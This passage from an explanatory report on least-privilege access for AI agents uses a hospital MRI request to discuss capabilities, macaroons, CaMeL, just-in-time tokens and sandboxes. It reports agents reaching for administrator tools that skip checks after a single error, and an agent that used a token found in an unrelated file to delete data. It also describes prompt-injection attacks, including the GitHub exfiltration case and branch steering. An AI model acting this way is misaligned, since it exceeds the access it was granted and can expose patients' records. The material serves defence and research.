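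The temporary errors account for much of the problem. GPT-5.2 began with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one after trying a single ordinary tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. In one case, a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, was enrolling a student in a biology course when the enrolment service returned an error with an instruction to retry. The model used an administrator's tool that skipped all checks, although two other ordinary tools were available.

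Switching tools after an error is often sensible, and the default prompt told agents they could try other tools but didn't mention privilege. Some of the high rates may therefore reflect missing instructions more than disregard for limits. But the measure is also lenient, because using a powerful tool no longer counts against an agent once it has tried all three ordinary ones, even though retrying any of the three would have worked.

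### Instructions, labels and further training

Ordinary safety training does not seem to teach models to avoid over-privileged tools. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. Harmful behaviour fell sharply in both, but the rate of over-privileged tool use fell from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. This is plausible because a model that refuses every harmful request can still use more privileges than it needs for harmless ones.

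Yang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told agents to use the minimum permissions and to retry at the same level before moving up. This helped at first, but the effect weakened as errors accumulated.

In October, Parkinson and colleagues repeated the test on eight models and added a label to each tool. A tool that changes an employee's manager through the usual personnel system might be labeled "write, cost 3/10", and one that writes directly to the database might be labeled "administer, cost 8/10". The labels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, which halved the rate for the model that improved most. Labels giving each tool's response time had no such effect, so the reduction came from the information about privilege.

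On most models, though, the labels alone mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the agent had tried every ordinary one. Adding the least-privilege instruction worked better. In the best case, the share of scenarios an agent completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Labels are easy to add, and a hospital might as well use them, but an agent that still fails to finish safely in about half of cases needs firmer limits. Where an ordinary tool is enough, the hospital can take the powerful one away.

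Further training had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues first trained small Qwen models on examples of good tool choices, then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score. An agent gained 1 point for completing the task with ordinary tools alone and lost 1 point for using a powerful tool too early. Qwen3-8B's over-privileged rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and the rate for a smaller model that reasons at length before acting fell to 18.9%. General knowledge and mathematics scores barely changed. The training scenarios did not overlap with the test but had the same design, including ordinary tools that fail once and then work. The models may partly have learned that retrying works in this setting, which would help less when a service is really down.

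Developers have released newer models since these tests. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, drafted the labels for Parkinson and colleagues but was not among the eight models they tested. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did well in Lee and colleagues' tests, which gives some reason to expect lower rates from recent models. However, those agents were deciding whether to look something up at all, while ToolPrivBench tests what an agent does right after the proper tool fails.

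## Capability-based security

Once a hospital has decided what the MRI request needs, it has to give the agent that much access and no more, which it could do with capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. *Early Capability Architectures* credits Dennis and Van Horn of MIT with introducing the word in 1966. In their design for computers that ran several people's programs at once, each computation had a numbered list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to one object, such as a segment of memory, and recorded whether the computation could read it, write to it or run it. The computation used an object by giving its number on the list, so it could not even refer to an object that wasn't listed.

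### Access control lists

The file systems of Unix and Windows NT use access control lists instead. For each file, the system keeps a list of who may open it and what they may do with it. A program that wants the file gives only the file's name, and the system checks the list for the user the program is running for, so what the program may do depends on its identity.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) rejects the common view that access control lists and capabilities are two ways of storing the same facts. A table with a row for each user and a column for each file can represent both, since each column is an access control list and each row is a list of capabilities. But the table leaves out how programs use their rights and pass them on. Under an access control list, a program uses its user's authority without selecting it. The paper calls this ambient authority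 and compares it to a world where doors have no keys and open for the right people.

Access control lists also tend to be coarse, because administrators write them in terms of user accounts, and every program a user starts gets all of that user's rights. With capabilities, each running program can have its own rights. A doctor could then run one agent that can read a whole chart and another that can read only imaging orders. Lists make it easy to see who can open a given chart, and HIPAA's role-based policies have a similar form. A hospital would probably keep lists for its staff and use capabilities to give an agent part of a person's access.

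### The confused deputy

The classic case for capabilities is a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells it roughly as follows:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates programs into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX.
2. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it the right to write to files in that directory.
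3. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL.
4. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The system found that the compiler had the right to write there and allowed it, and the debugging output destroyed the billing records.

Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could not refuse all writes to SYSX, because some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. Checking only for BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare let the compiler specify whether it was using its own authority or the user's, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and by then the rule for opening a file contained fourteen logical operators.

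A stricter access control list would not have helped, because the compiler needed to write in SYSX and the list did not record why. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and a user who wanted debugging output would hand over another for the output file. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for it to hand over, and could not make the compiler write to it by typing its name.

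An agent that reads hostile text while holding its user's credentials is in much the same position as the compiler. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the user's authority. Iyer and Suresh Babu call language-model agents "confused deputies by construction", because they act on natural-language instructions that an attacker may have written. In the GitHub attack described earlier, a stranger had no access to the private repositories, but the agent could open them with the user's token.

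A compiler's code can ensure that the capabilities for its statistics file and output file are each used only for their own purpose, but a language model offers no such assurance. A planted sentence might lead an agent with one capability for a chart and another for sending messages to combine them. Miller and colleagues concede that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confusion but does not guarantee it. Capabilities stop hostile text from expanding an agent's access, but not from misdirecting the access the agent already has.

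### Passing capabilities on and taking them back

A program that holds a capability can delegate by giving another program a copy of it or a weaker version. Giving a weaker version is called attenuation. For example, an application that can read a patient's whole chart might create a small intermediary program that answers only requests for imaging orders, and give the agent a capability to use it.

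Critics have long claimed that capabilities spread uncontrollably because any holder can pass them on. Miller and colleagues trace much of this belief to a 1984 argument by Boebert. In his example, a less trusted program has a capability to write to a low-security area and stores that capability in the area itself. A more trusted program, which is allowed to read the area, picks up the capability and uses it to leak secrets there.

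Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if programs can send capabilities wherever they can send data, which most capability systems prevent. In those systems, a program can pass a capability to another program only if it already holds a capability for reaching that program. To confine a group of programs, the designer gives none of them a capability for reaching anything outside the group.

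Another claim, that nobody can revoke a capability once they have handed it out, is literally true, but an application can still cut off access if the agent's requests pass through a go-between. When the MRI request is finished, the application tells the go-between to stop forwarding requests. The agent and any others that received a copy still have the capability, but it no longer does anything. Redell described this method in 1974. Miller and Shapiro add in *Paradigm Regained* that the supposed proofs against capabilities looked only at which program has access to what, and so left out the effect of the go-between's behaviour.

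In a mailing-list post named after the paper *Capability Myths Demolished*, Frantz (2015) quotes another member, Jerry Leichter, who objects that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering criticisms with extensions to the model. The objection seems unfair on revocation, since a go-between is an ordinary program rather than an extension to the model. It is stronger on confinement, where the reply depends on a system that keeps capabilities separate from data. Miller and colleagues accept that Boebert's result holds for systems that do not separate them. Web services generally don't, because their credentials are strings of characters, and an agent that has a token in its context can paste it into an email.

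### Capabilities for the MRI request

Suppose the clerk opens patient 4471's record and presses the button for imaging requests. The application, which has the clerk's access, gives the agent one capability for the relevant sections of that record and another for the patient's coverage. It does not give the agent the patient search tool, because the agent could use it to find any patient.

The agent also has to message the insurer, which nobody has identified yet. Under Progent, the hospital had to allow messages to every insurer at first or ask the clerk to approve one later. With capabilities, the coverage tool can return the insurer's name together with a capability to message it. Because the agent never has a general messaging tool, it can't send the chart to an address in a planted instruction.

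The application should keep the capabilities outside the model's context and let the model refer to them by number, much as programs did in the 1966 design. If the agent leaks a number, an outsider can't use it to gain access.

When the insurer asks for the notes of the last orthopaedic visit, the clerk can add a capability for them. If it asks for the entire chart, the application should not offer a capability for that in a payment task. Like Progent, capabilities do not limit what the agent copies from the sections it may read.

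### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) introduced a credential that brings attenuation to web services. A macaroon is a token with a list of conditions, called caveats, and it authorizes a request only if every caveat holds. Anyone who has a macaroon can add caveats without contacting the issuing service, but cannot remove any.

The method relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can work back from the code to the key. The service starts with a secret key K and a random number n, and each caveat c extends a chain:

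s₀ = HMAC(K, n)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂)

The macaroon contains n, both caveats and only the last code, s₂. To add a third caveat, the holder computes HMAC(s₂, c₃) and replaces s₂ with the result. Removing the second caveat would require s₁, which the holder cannot recover from s₂. The service knows K, so it can recompute the chain and detect any tampering.

For the MRI, the hospital's application could add these caveats before giving the agent access:

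```
operation == read
patient == 4471
section in ["imaging orders", "diagnoses",
            "earlier imaging", "treatments tried"]
client == "imaging-request application"
```

If the agent asks a second agent to summarise earlier scans, the application can add `section == "earlier imaging"` and pass on the result. The record system then enforces the narrower limit, unlike the usual OAuth mechanisms.

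A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service. The record system might release a patient's chart only with proof from the hospital's scheduling system that the patient still has an open imaging request. This would give the record system some evidence of why the chart was requested, which it often lacks.

Macaroons can be set to expire within seconds. Birgisson and colleagues also suggest revoking them through a caveat that requires a check against a revocation service. The main technical drawback of macaroons is that only the issuing service can verify the basic version. They are also bearer credentials, so anyone who copies one can use it wherever its caveats hold.

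In slides on deploying macaroons, Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard as one reason not to use them. He also shows how standard OAuth fields, such as scope and expiry, can act as caveats, so a service could add macaroons to its OAuth system without replacing it.

### How CaMeL works

Macaroons restrict what an agent can reach, while CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", restricts what the agent does with it. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

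1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. It never receives the results of tool calls.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the calls.
3. When the plan needs something extracted from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores the answer as a variable.
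4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and keeps track of which values came from which others.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a short Python function checks the tool, its arguments and their tags. It then allows or denies the call.

A plan for the MRI might look like this, where `PROTOCOL` is the hospital's list of sections that insurers may receive:

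```
notes    = read_chart(patient=4471, sections=PROTOCOL)
coverage = read_coverage(patient=4471)
evidence = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Extract the findings that support a knee MRI", notes)
send_message(recipient=coverage.insurer, body=evidence)
```

A scanned letter in the chart might contain a planted instruction to send everything to an outside address. The quarantined model may follow it, but that model has no tools, so the most it can do is return bad evidence. The planning model never receives the letter, so the instruction cannot add a tool call to the plan.

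Separating the models is not enough. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues found in his 2023 proposal, which had two models but no tags. For example, a user might ask the agent to send Bob a document, with Bob's address in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes changes the address, and the agent follows the correct plan but sends the document to the wrong recipient.

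The tags prevent this. The policy for sending messages can require that the recipient come from a trusted source and be allowed to read the message. An address taken from the meeting notes fails the first condition, so the system blocks the message or asks the user. In the MRI plan, the insurer's name comes from the hospital's coverage records and passes.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) confirms the difference with machine-checked definitions. Without tags, a quarantined model can quote private notes in a reply that the plan then sends, and adding tags blocks all such messages. An attacker who can see refused requests and their arguments may still learn something about the notes, but revealing only which tool the system refused is harmless.

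CaMeL also benefits a hospital because the company running the planning model receives the clerk's request but none of the chart. Willison notes that the quarantined model can be smaller and might run on the user's own machine.

CaMeL does less to limit how much information is shared. If the insurer may read the notes, the policy allows the message no matter how much of the notes the quarantined model copied into it. The hospital could mark notes that mention a patient's drinking as off-limits to insurers. But an extract from such a note would inherit the restriction even if it described only the patient's knee, and someone would have to release it by hand.

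### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL stops nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, the benchmark Shi and colleagues also used to test Progent. Accounts differ on how much it reduces task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to an ordinary agent's, while Tallam and Miller's *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) puts its completion rate at 67%.

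Later tests gave lower figures. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without any attacks, and it completed 49. Another 22 failed because the plan did not do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might fix. CaMeL's security policies blocked most of the remaining 26 even though they were harmless, and better planning will help less with these. In ordinary use, the system could ask the user to approve blocked calls, which would let the task continue but take up the user's time.

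*SecureClaw* (2026) introduces a rival system of the same name and compares it with adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 tasks when not under attack. SecureClaw and Progent each completed 59, but at least 20 attacks succeeded against Progent. A hospital might accept fewer completed tasks from an agent that sends charts to outsiders, but probably not from one that only drafts summaries.

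CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than defences that rely on prompts or filters, partly because it writes whole programs. Tallam and Miller estimate that an agent could take more than ten seconds to process ten emails, but they base this on the speed of GPT-4, which is now an old model.

### How CaMeL's tags differ from capabilities

In CaMeL, the interpreter can call every tool the plan mentions, but each call goes ahead only if a policy allows it. CaMeL's tags are not capabilities in the original sense, because possessing tagged data gives a program no right to act.

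| | Access control list | Capability | CaMeL's tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached to | A resource | The program that holds it | A piece of data |
| Records | Who may use the resource | What its holder may use | Where the data came from and who may read it |
| A call succeeds if | The caller is on the list | The caller holds the capability | A policy accepts the tags of the arguments |

CaMeL's tags are closer to what Saltzer and Schroeder called putting strings on information. A classical capability would limit the agent to patient 4471's chart but would not control where the contents went afterwards. The tags control that but don't limit which charts the agent can read, so a hospital could sensibly use both. It could give the interpreter a macaroon for one chart and use CaMeL to control where the interpreter sends the contents.

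### Systems that build on CaMeL

CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, so they are poorly suited to rules about a whole task. The hospital might want the agent to close every request it opens, or to get the clerk's approval before messaging an insurer. CaMeLoT checks such rules before the agent calls any tool. It translates the plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, software that examines every possible path through them. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives an example of the violation and tries again.

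In a test with seven unsafe plans for responding to a cyberattack, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose rules that CaMeL cannot easily express, so the gap was expected. CaMeLoT still needs CaMeL, because some facts, such as who can read a file, may be known only when the plan runs. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce the security conditions in 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies.

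*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to systems of several agents, where text planted in a database can pass from one agent to the next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model never sees the screen, so it must write out in advance what to do in each situation that might arise. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo, and roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that did not run.

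On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, these agents kept up to 57% of the performance of the best commercial models. They were also open to a new attack, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice can lead the agent to follow the plan's existing branch for closing such notices, and the click then opens the attacker's site. The researchers left out CaMeL's policies because the safety of a click depends on what is at that point on the screen. Christodorescu and colleagues similarly observe that CaMeL assumes an agent's tools have clear meanings.

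Tallam and Miller criticise the assumption that the user's request is safe, since an attacker might trick a user into pasting a malicious one. They also warn about indirect leaks. If a plan contacts a website once for each of a patient's earlier scans, the website's owner can count the scans. They suggest stricter checks for such loops, and lighter checks for low-risk actions so that the system blocks less ordinary work.

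### Where capabilities run out

If the hospital's record system accepts only a token that covers every chart, the hospital has to put its own server in front of the system to offer narrower access. The server would hold the broad token and give agents narrow capabilities. This protects against a misled agent, but the server can now read every chart and becomes a deputy that an attacker might confuse instead. If the server is a short program with fixed rules, it is at least much easier to check than a language model.

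For some tasks, an agent cannot know what it needs until it has read something untrusted. The insurer's reply determines which notes the agent should fetch next, but CaMeL's planning model must not read the reply. The hospital could prepare a branch for each document insurers commonly request and have the quarantined model choose a branch. An attacker could then trigger the wrong branch but could not add a new one. A person would still have to handle unusual requests. Foerster and colleagues describe Fides, a similar system that plans one action at a time while hiding tool results from the planner, but they conclude that it too has trouble when untrusted data specify the steps.

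Somebody also has to write the policies. Debenedetti and colleagues, whom Willison quotes, acknowledge that CaMeL suffers from "users needing to codify and specify security policies and maintain them". Willison admits that after two decades in application security he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's cloud permission system. Tallam and Miller expect organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules, and recommend shared rules that staff can test. The hospital agent has only five tools, so its policies would be short.

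## Just-in-time permissions

A capability for patient 4471's chart keeps working after the insurer has approved the scan, unless somebody remembers to revoke it. With a just-in-time permission, the system grants access when a task needs it and withdraws it soon afterwards. The alternative, standing access, stays in force whether or not a task needs it.

### The cycle

For the MRI request, a just-in-time system might work like this:

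1. The application requests access to four sections of patient 4471's chart and gives the clerk's open imaging request as the reason.
2. An issuing service checks the request against the hospital's policy. It approves routine requests itself and sends the rest to a person.
3. The service issues a credential for those four sections that lasts ten minutes.
4. The agent reads the sections.
5. The credential expires, or the application gives it up early.
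6. The service logs the request, the reason, the approver and the times.

Cloud companies first built just-in-time permission systems for human administrators. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* describes how an organisation decides in advance who may request a role, whether they must justify the request, whether someone has to approve it, and how long the role can last. The system removes the role when the time is up.

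Most organisations still rely heavily on standing access. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft analysis of several clouds, which found that users and software used only 1% of their permissions. If the hospital agent handles 20 imaging requests a day and needs a chart for five minutes each time, it needs access for 100 of the day's 1,440 minutes, and to only one chart at a time. Standing access would leave every patient's chart open all day.

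The cycle also suits the minimum necessary standard because each credential comes with a purpose, which the log keeps for an auditor.

### Token exchange

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines OAuth's standard way to get a narrow credential from a broad one. The application sends the authorization server the clerk's token, the name of the service it wants to reach and the scopes it wants there. It can also send a token that identifies the agent. The server checks its policy and returns a new token, which lasts one minute in the standard's example.

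The application should make a separate exchange for each service, because a single request for two scopes at two services asks for both scopes at both services. If the services use the same scope names, a request meant to cover reading charts and writing to a document store would also cover writing to charts.

An exchange leaves the clerk's token valid, so the application has to keep it from the agent. Revoking the clerk's token does not automatically revoke the agent's. If the hospital dismisses the clerk at noon, a token the agent received at 11:59 may keep working until it expires, which is a good reason to keep token lifetimes short.

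The standard has a field for recording that an agent is acting for someone, but services don't use it consistently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format.

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers use token exchange in an extension for companies, which became stable in June. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, writes that repeated consent prompts had been one of companies' biggest complaints. The Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* describes how the extension avoids them. The clerk signs in once to the hospital's identity provider, the service that manages staff accounts. When the agent needs a tool server, the application exchanges that sign-in for a signed statement that this user may reach this server through this application. The statement works once and expires within minutes. The application exchanges it for an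 access token, which lasts 300 seconds in the documentation's example. There is no refresh token (a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens), so the application has to return to the identity provider for each new access token.

This gives the hospital a chance every five minutes to end the agent's access. But the statement lists a user, an application, a server and some scopes, and has no required field for a task. The application can also request new statements automatically all day, and if the identity provider always issues one, the agent effectively has standing access. To prevent this, the hospital would have to make its identity provider check something else, such as whether the clerk still has an imaging request open.

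### Step-up scopes

An agent often finds partway through a task that it needs another permission. The Model Context Protocol's current specification, from July 2026, handles this with step-up authorization. Suppose an agent's token has a scope for reading files, and the agent tries to write a file. The server refuses the call and names the scope for writing. The application then requests a new token that covers both scopes and retries the call.

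The application asks for the old scopes as well because it would otherwise lose permissions that it needs for other operations. The flow has no matching step for giving a scope back. If tasks 1 to k need the sets of permissions N₁ to Nₖ, an application that keeps stepping up will end with

G = N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ … ∪ Nₖ

and the excess for the latest task is G − Nₖ. If the hospital agent handles the MRI request and then summarises a chart over the same connection, it will still have permission to message insurers while it writes the summary. The application can avoid this by starting each task with a fresh, narrow token.

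Servers can also add to the excess. The protocol's security guidance lets a server name only the scope that the refused call needs, but recommends adding related scopes that people commonly use together, giving up some least privilege so that users see fewer prompts.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens, which limit the damage if one leaks. Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) notes that the July revision also documents how applications can request refresh tokens, which agents on long tasks may need. A refresh token largely undoes the time limit on the agent, since the application can keep renewing the agent's access without asking anyone.

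Some software has made adding permissions as they are needed harder than it should be. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (February 2026), a user of the programming tool Cursor reported that the only way to add a scope was to log out completely and consent again. People who have to do that will probably grant everything at the start next time.

### Cloud accounts for agents

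Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named owner, an explicit purpose and roles based on its tasks. Microsoft's identity service, Entra, can also put time limits on an agent's access. Google Cloud says its privilege manager includes just-in-time access for the accounts that automated tasks run under. According to Parkinson and colleagues, GitHub can issue apps tokens that last an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions.

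But organisations have to choose these limits. Microsoft warns that Entra allows every token request from an agent until an administrator sets a policy that blocks unapproved agents. In Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026), a tester found no restriction on the roles an administrator could assign to an agent in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Even the powerful Owner role was available. An agent with that role as standing access would have far too much authority.

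### Putting a price on access

A system that approves or denies each request may not account for how much access an agent already has and how often it has asked. Researchers have worked on this problem for human users since at least 2004, when JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, proposed that intelligence agencies measure risk in tokens. One token would represent the risk of letting an average employee with Secret clearance see one electronic document for one day. Riskier access would require more tokens, and an employee who needed extra tokens would ask a manager.

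Later schemes let employees buy tokens in a market or charged them more for powerful roles. Parkinson and colleagues, who review this work, report that its designers worried people would find the decisions a burden and would spend any leftover budget before it expired. The schemes also depended on people saving their budget to avoid an audit. An agent can compare prices at every step without getting tired, but the threat of an audit doesn't deter it, so something outside the agent must enforce the budget.

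Parkinson and colleagues propose to do this with elastic least privilege. It has five parts:

- The baseline is the small set of permissions an agent always has, at no cost.
- The envelope is the most it can obtain without its owner changing the policy.
- The ceiling forbids certain combinations of permissions in one session, whatever the budget.
- A lease sets how long the agent may keep each extra permission.
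- The budget pays for extra permissions by the minute and refills over time.

The cost per minute of an agent's extra permissions is

cost = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each permission has a power weight w, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering (changing settings or other people's access). The multiplier s rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. It equals 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of that combination the session already has. Under a ceiling based on Meta's Rule of Two, a session with one of the three properties has a multiplier of 1.5, and a session with two has a multiplier of 3. Adding the third would make the multiplier infinite, so the issuing service refuses it.

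The factor h makes repeated requests use more of the budget. It starts at 1, and in the paper's example each earlier request, including any that the service refused, adds at most 0.25, and that addition halves every 30 minutes. A lease in the example lasts at most 60/w minutes, so an agent can keep a read permission for an hour and a write permission for 20 minutes. The budget holds 600 units and refills by 5 a minute. If it reaches zero, the service withdraws all the extra permissions at once.

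### The MRI request with a budget

Suppose the hospital uses the same settings and its agent's baseline includes coverage records. Those records are sensitive, so the session starts with one of the three properties and a multiplier of 1.5. The agent leases read access to the chart for four minutes, gives it up, then leases permission to message the insurer for two minutes. Messaging counts as a write and adds the second property, which raises the multiplier to 3. The earlier request makes h about 1.23.

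| Minutes | Extra permission | Calculation | Cost per minute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Read the chart | 1.5 × 1 × 1 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 4 to 6 | Message the insurer | 3 × 1.23 × 3 | 11.1 | 22 |

The task uses about 28 units. If the agent had requested both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have used 3 × (1 + 3) × 20 = 240 units. The agent's planner, usually the model itself, receives these figures before it chooses a tool, along with the number of units its unused permissions are consuming.

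The budget refills by 300 units an hour, which would cover about five careful requests. It would cover ten if the charge for repeated requests did not carry over from one task to the next. A busy billing office would need a larger budget or a smaller charge. Parkinson and colleagues chose their settings only to illustrate the model and leave calibration to later research.

The MRI task also exceeds the ceiling because it has all three properties, so the service will not let the agent read the insurer's reply. A new session doesn't help if it also needs all three. The hospital would have to approve an exception, or have a clerk read the reply and select the requested note from a list so that the agent never sees the insurer's text.

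In Parkinson and colleagues' simulated GitHub attack, a planted instruction makes the agent request access to one private repository a minute. Over eight requests, its budget use rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, and it cannot get a ninth permission. The service then asks the owner a single question, which grows to cover 22 repositories. The budget runs out about 18 minutes after the first request, and the service withdraws all eight permissions. By then, the agent has had at least 11 minutes to read each of the eight repositories. The ceiling, not the budget, stops it from publishing the code.

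### Limits of the proposal

Elastic least privilege is a proposal with no reported results. The central question is whether models will respond to the prices. Parkinson and colleagues accept that a planner might ignore the prices, or might save so much budget that it fails to finish its task. The October test of privilege labels on tools partly answers the question. On most models, the labels alone mainly delayed the choice of a powerful tool.

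The researchers acknowledge several other weaknesses. The absolute costs are arbitrary, although their order need not be. An attacker who controls an agent can spend its budget to block legitimate work. A budget that is too small makes the agent useless, and one that is too large does not restrain it. An attacker can also infer from the costs which resources are sensitive.

The hardest assumption to satisfy with just-in-time permissions is that the agent can act only through the issuing service. The PocketOS agent found a token in an unrelated file, and a budget would not have counted that token because the service never issued it.

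The budget's guarantee is rather weak for a hospital. If an agent starts with a full budget, its extra permissions over one hour can add up to at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 weighted minutes, apart from any extra budget the owner approves. With read permissions alone, that is 900 minutes of access, or 600 with the multiplier of 1.5. But an agent may need only seconds to read a chart. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their bound "limits exposure rather than harm", so they would put anything whose misuse is irreversible under the ceiling or require approval for each use.

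### What expiry achieves

Expiry works best against stolen or forgotten credentials. If the token the PocketOS agent found had expired when the job it was created for ended, the service would have rejected the deletion.

Expiry protects much less against an attack during the task. In Invariant Labs' attack on GitHub users, the agent read the planted issue and leaked the private data in the same session, while it still needed a working token for its task. Even a very short lifetime may be too long. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a token that lasted one minute would have left enough time for it.

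Time limits chosen for people are a poor guide for agents because an agent could open hundreds of charts in the ten minutes a clerk might take to open three. The hospital should also limit how many records a credential covers, which is closer to the minimum necessary standard than a time limit is.

For the most dangerous operations, a permission can cover a single call. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) points out that under the current protocol, a scope that a user granted three hours ago still allows an agent to delete a production database, even if the user has left. The protocol has no standard way for a server to require a fresh sign-in. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, recommends a single-use approval that expires quickly and covers only one user and one operation with specific arguments. This would prevent an agent from getting approval for a harmless operation and using it for a different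 one. Surapani and colleagues likewise argue for authorizing each action instead of trusting an agent because it received a broad credential at the start.

Withdrawing a permission doesn't remove what the agent has already read from its context, so the hospital should discard the context when the task ends. Withdrawal also isn't instant, because services may have cached the token and will finish calls already under way.

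Some tasks take longer than any sensible lease. The insurer may take three days to answer the MRI request, and keeping the agent's access open that long would give it access it doesn't need. The hospital can let the permissions lapse and have the application request new ones when the reply arrives. This takes more work to build than a refresh token, but the agent has no access to the chart while it waits.

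### When exceptions become routine

Every just-in-time system needs a way to handle requests that its designers did not foresee. Hospitals have long let staff "break the glass", which means overriding the normal access policy in an emergency. In some hospitals this became an ordinary way to open a record, which can happen when the normal policy denies staff access they need for their work.

Emarsys' *Privileged Access Management (PAM)* describes a similar exception for the company's engineers, who need a colleague's or manager's sign-off during business hours but get full access without approval when on call. That is reasonable for an engineer who has to fix a failure at night. Applying the same rule to an agent that works every night would be a mistake, because the exception would cover half of its work.

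An agent probably should not have an emergency override. Doctors have one because a delay can hurt a patient, but a request for an insurer's approval can usually wait for a clerk. If a doctor uses theirs and wants a summary, the agent can work under the doctor's access to that one chart and lose it when the doctor does.

When an agent's request goes to a person, Parkinson and colleagues would have the issuing service write the explanation from facts it already has, such as the task, the permissions requested and what the session has had access to. The agent should not write it, because a planted instruction can shape the text. Grouping requests also helps. An owner who gets one question about 22 private repositories during an issue summary is more likely to notice that something is wrong than one who gets 22 separate questions.

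The better remedy for frequent exceptions is to change the policy. Parkinson and colleagues propose regularly auditing the log for permissions to add to the baseline, because the agent has leased them in most of its recent tasks, and for baseline permissions to remove, because the agent never uses them. The owner decides whether to make each change. The researchers warn that frequent use shows a need for a permission but does not show that it is safe to hold permanently, and that many small, reasonable additions can add up to too much access.

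Suppose the agent asked for physiotherapy notes in 18 of its last 20 MRI requests. If the hospital adds the notes to the protocol just because the agent usually asks for them, it will be defining the minimum necessary as whatever agents usually take. The hospital should first find out whether the insurer used the notes.

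## Sandboxing

Just-in-time permissions don't restrict a token that an agent finds for itself, as the PocketOS agent did. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and processes a program can reach. It can block an agent's access to the file that holds such a token or to the service that accepts it.

### Files, networks and processes

Coding agents run commands on their users' computers, and a command normally has all the rights of the person who starts it. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the operating system starts a sandboxed command with fewer rights, and that every program the command starts inherits those limits. Inheritance matters because a single test command may start dozens of other programs.

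A sandbox can limit which folders a program can read or change, which outside addresses it can contact, and whether it can inspect or interfere with other running programs.

The operating system can enforce these limits itself, using Seatbelt on a Mac or bubblewrap on Linux. A container gives a program its own file system but usually shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own kernel. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes virtual machines as the strongest separation and the most work to set up.

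Anthropic chooses between these methods partly by how well users can supervise the agent. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a developer can usually judge whether a command is safe, so Claude Code, its coding agent, uses the operating system's sandbox and asks the developer about exceptions. Users of Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, often can't judge commands, so it runs its code in a virtual machine. The hospital's clerk is in the same position as Cowork's users, so the hospital should set limits the clerk never has to interpret.

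A sandbox needs both file and network limits because an attacker can use a gap in one to defeat the other. If a hijacked agent has unrestricted network access, it can send out any secret it can read. If it can change any file, it can alter a program that later runs outside the sandbox with full network access.

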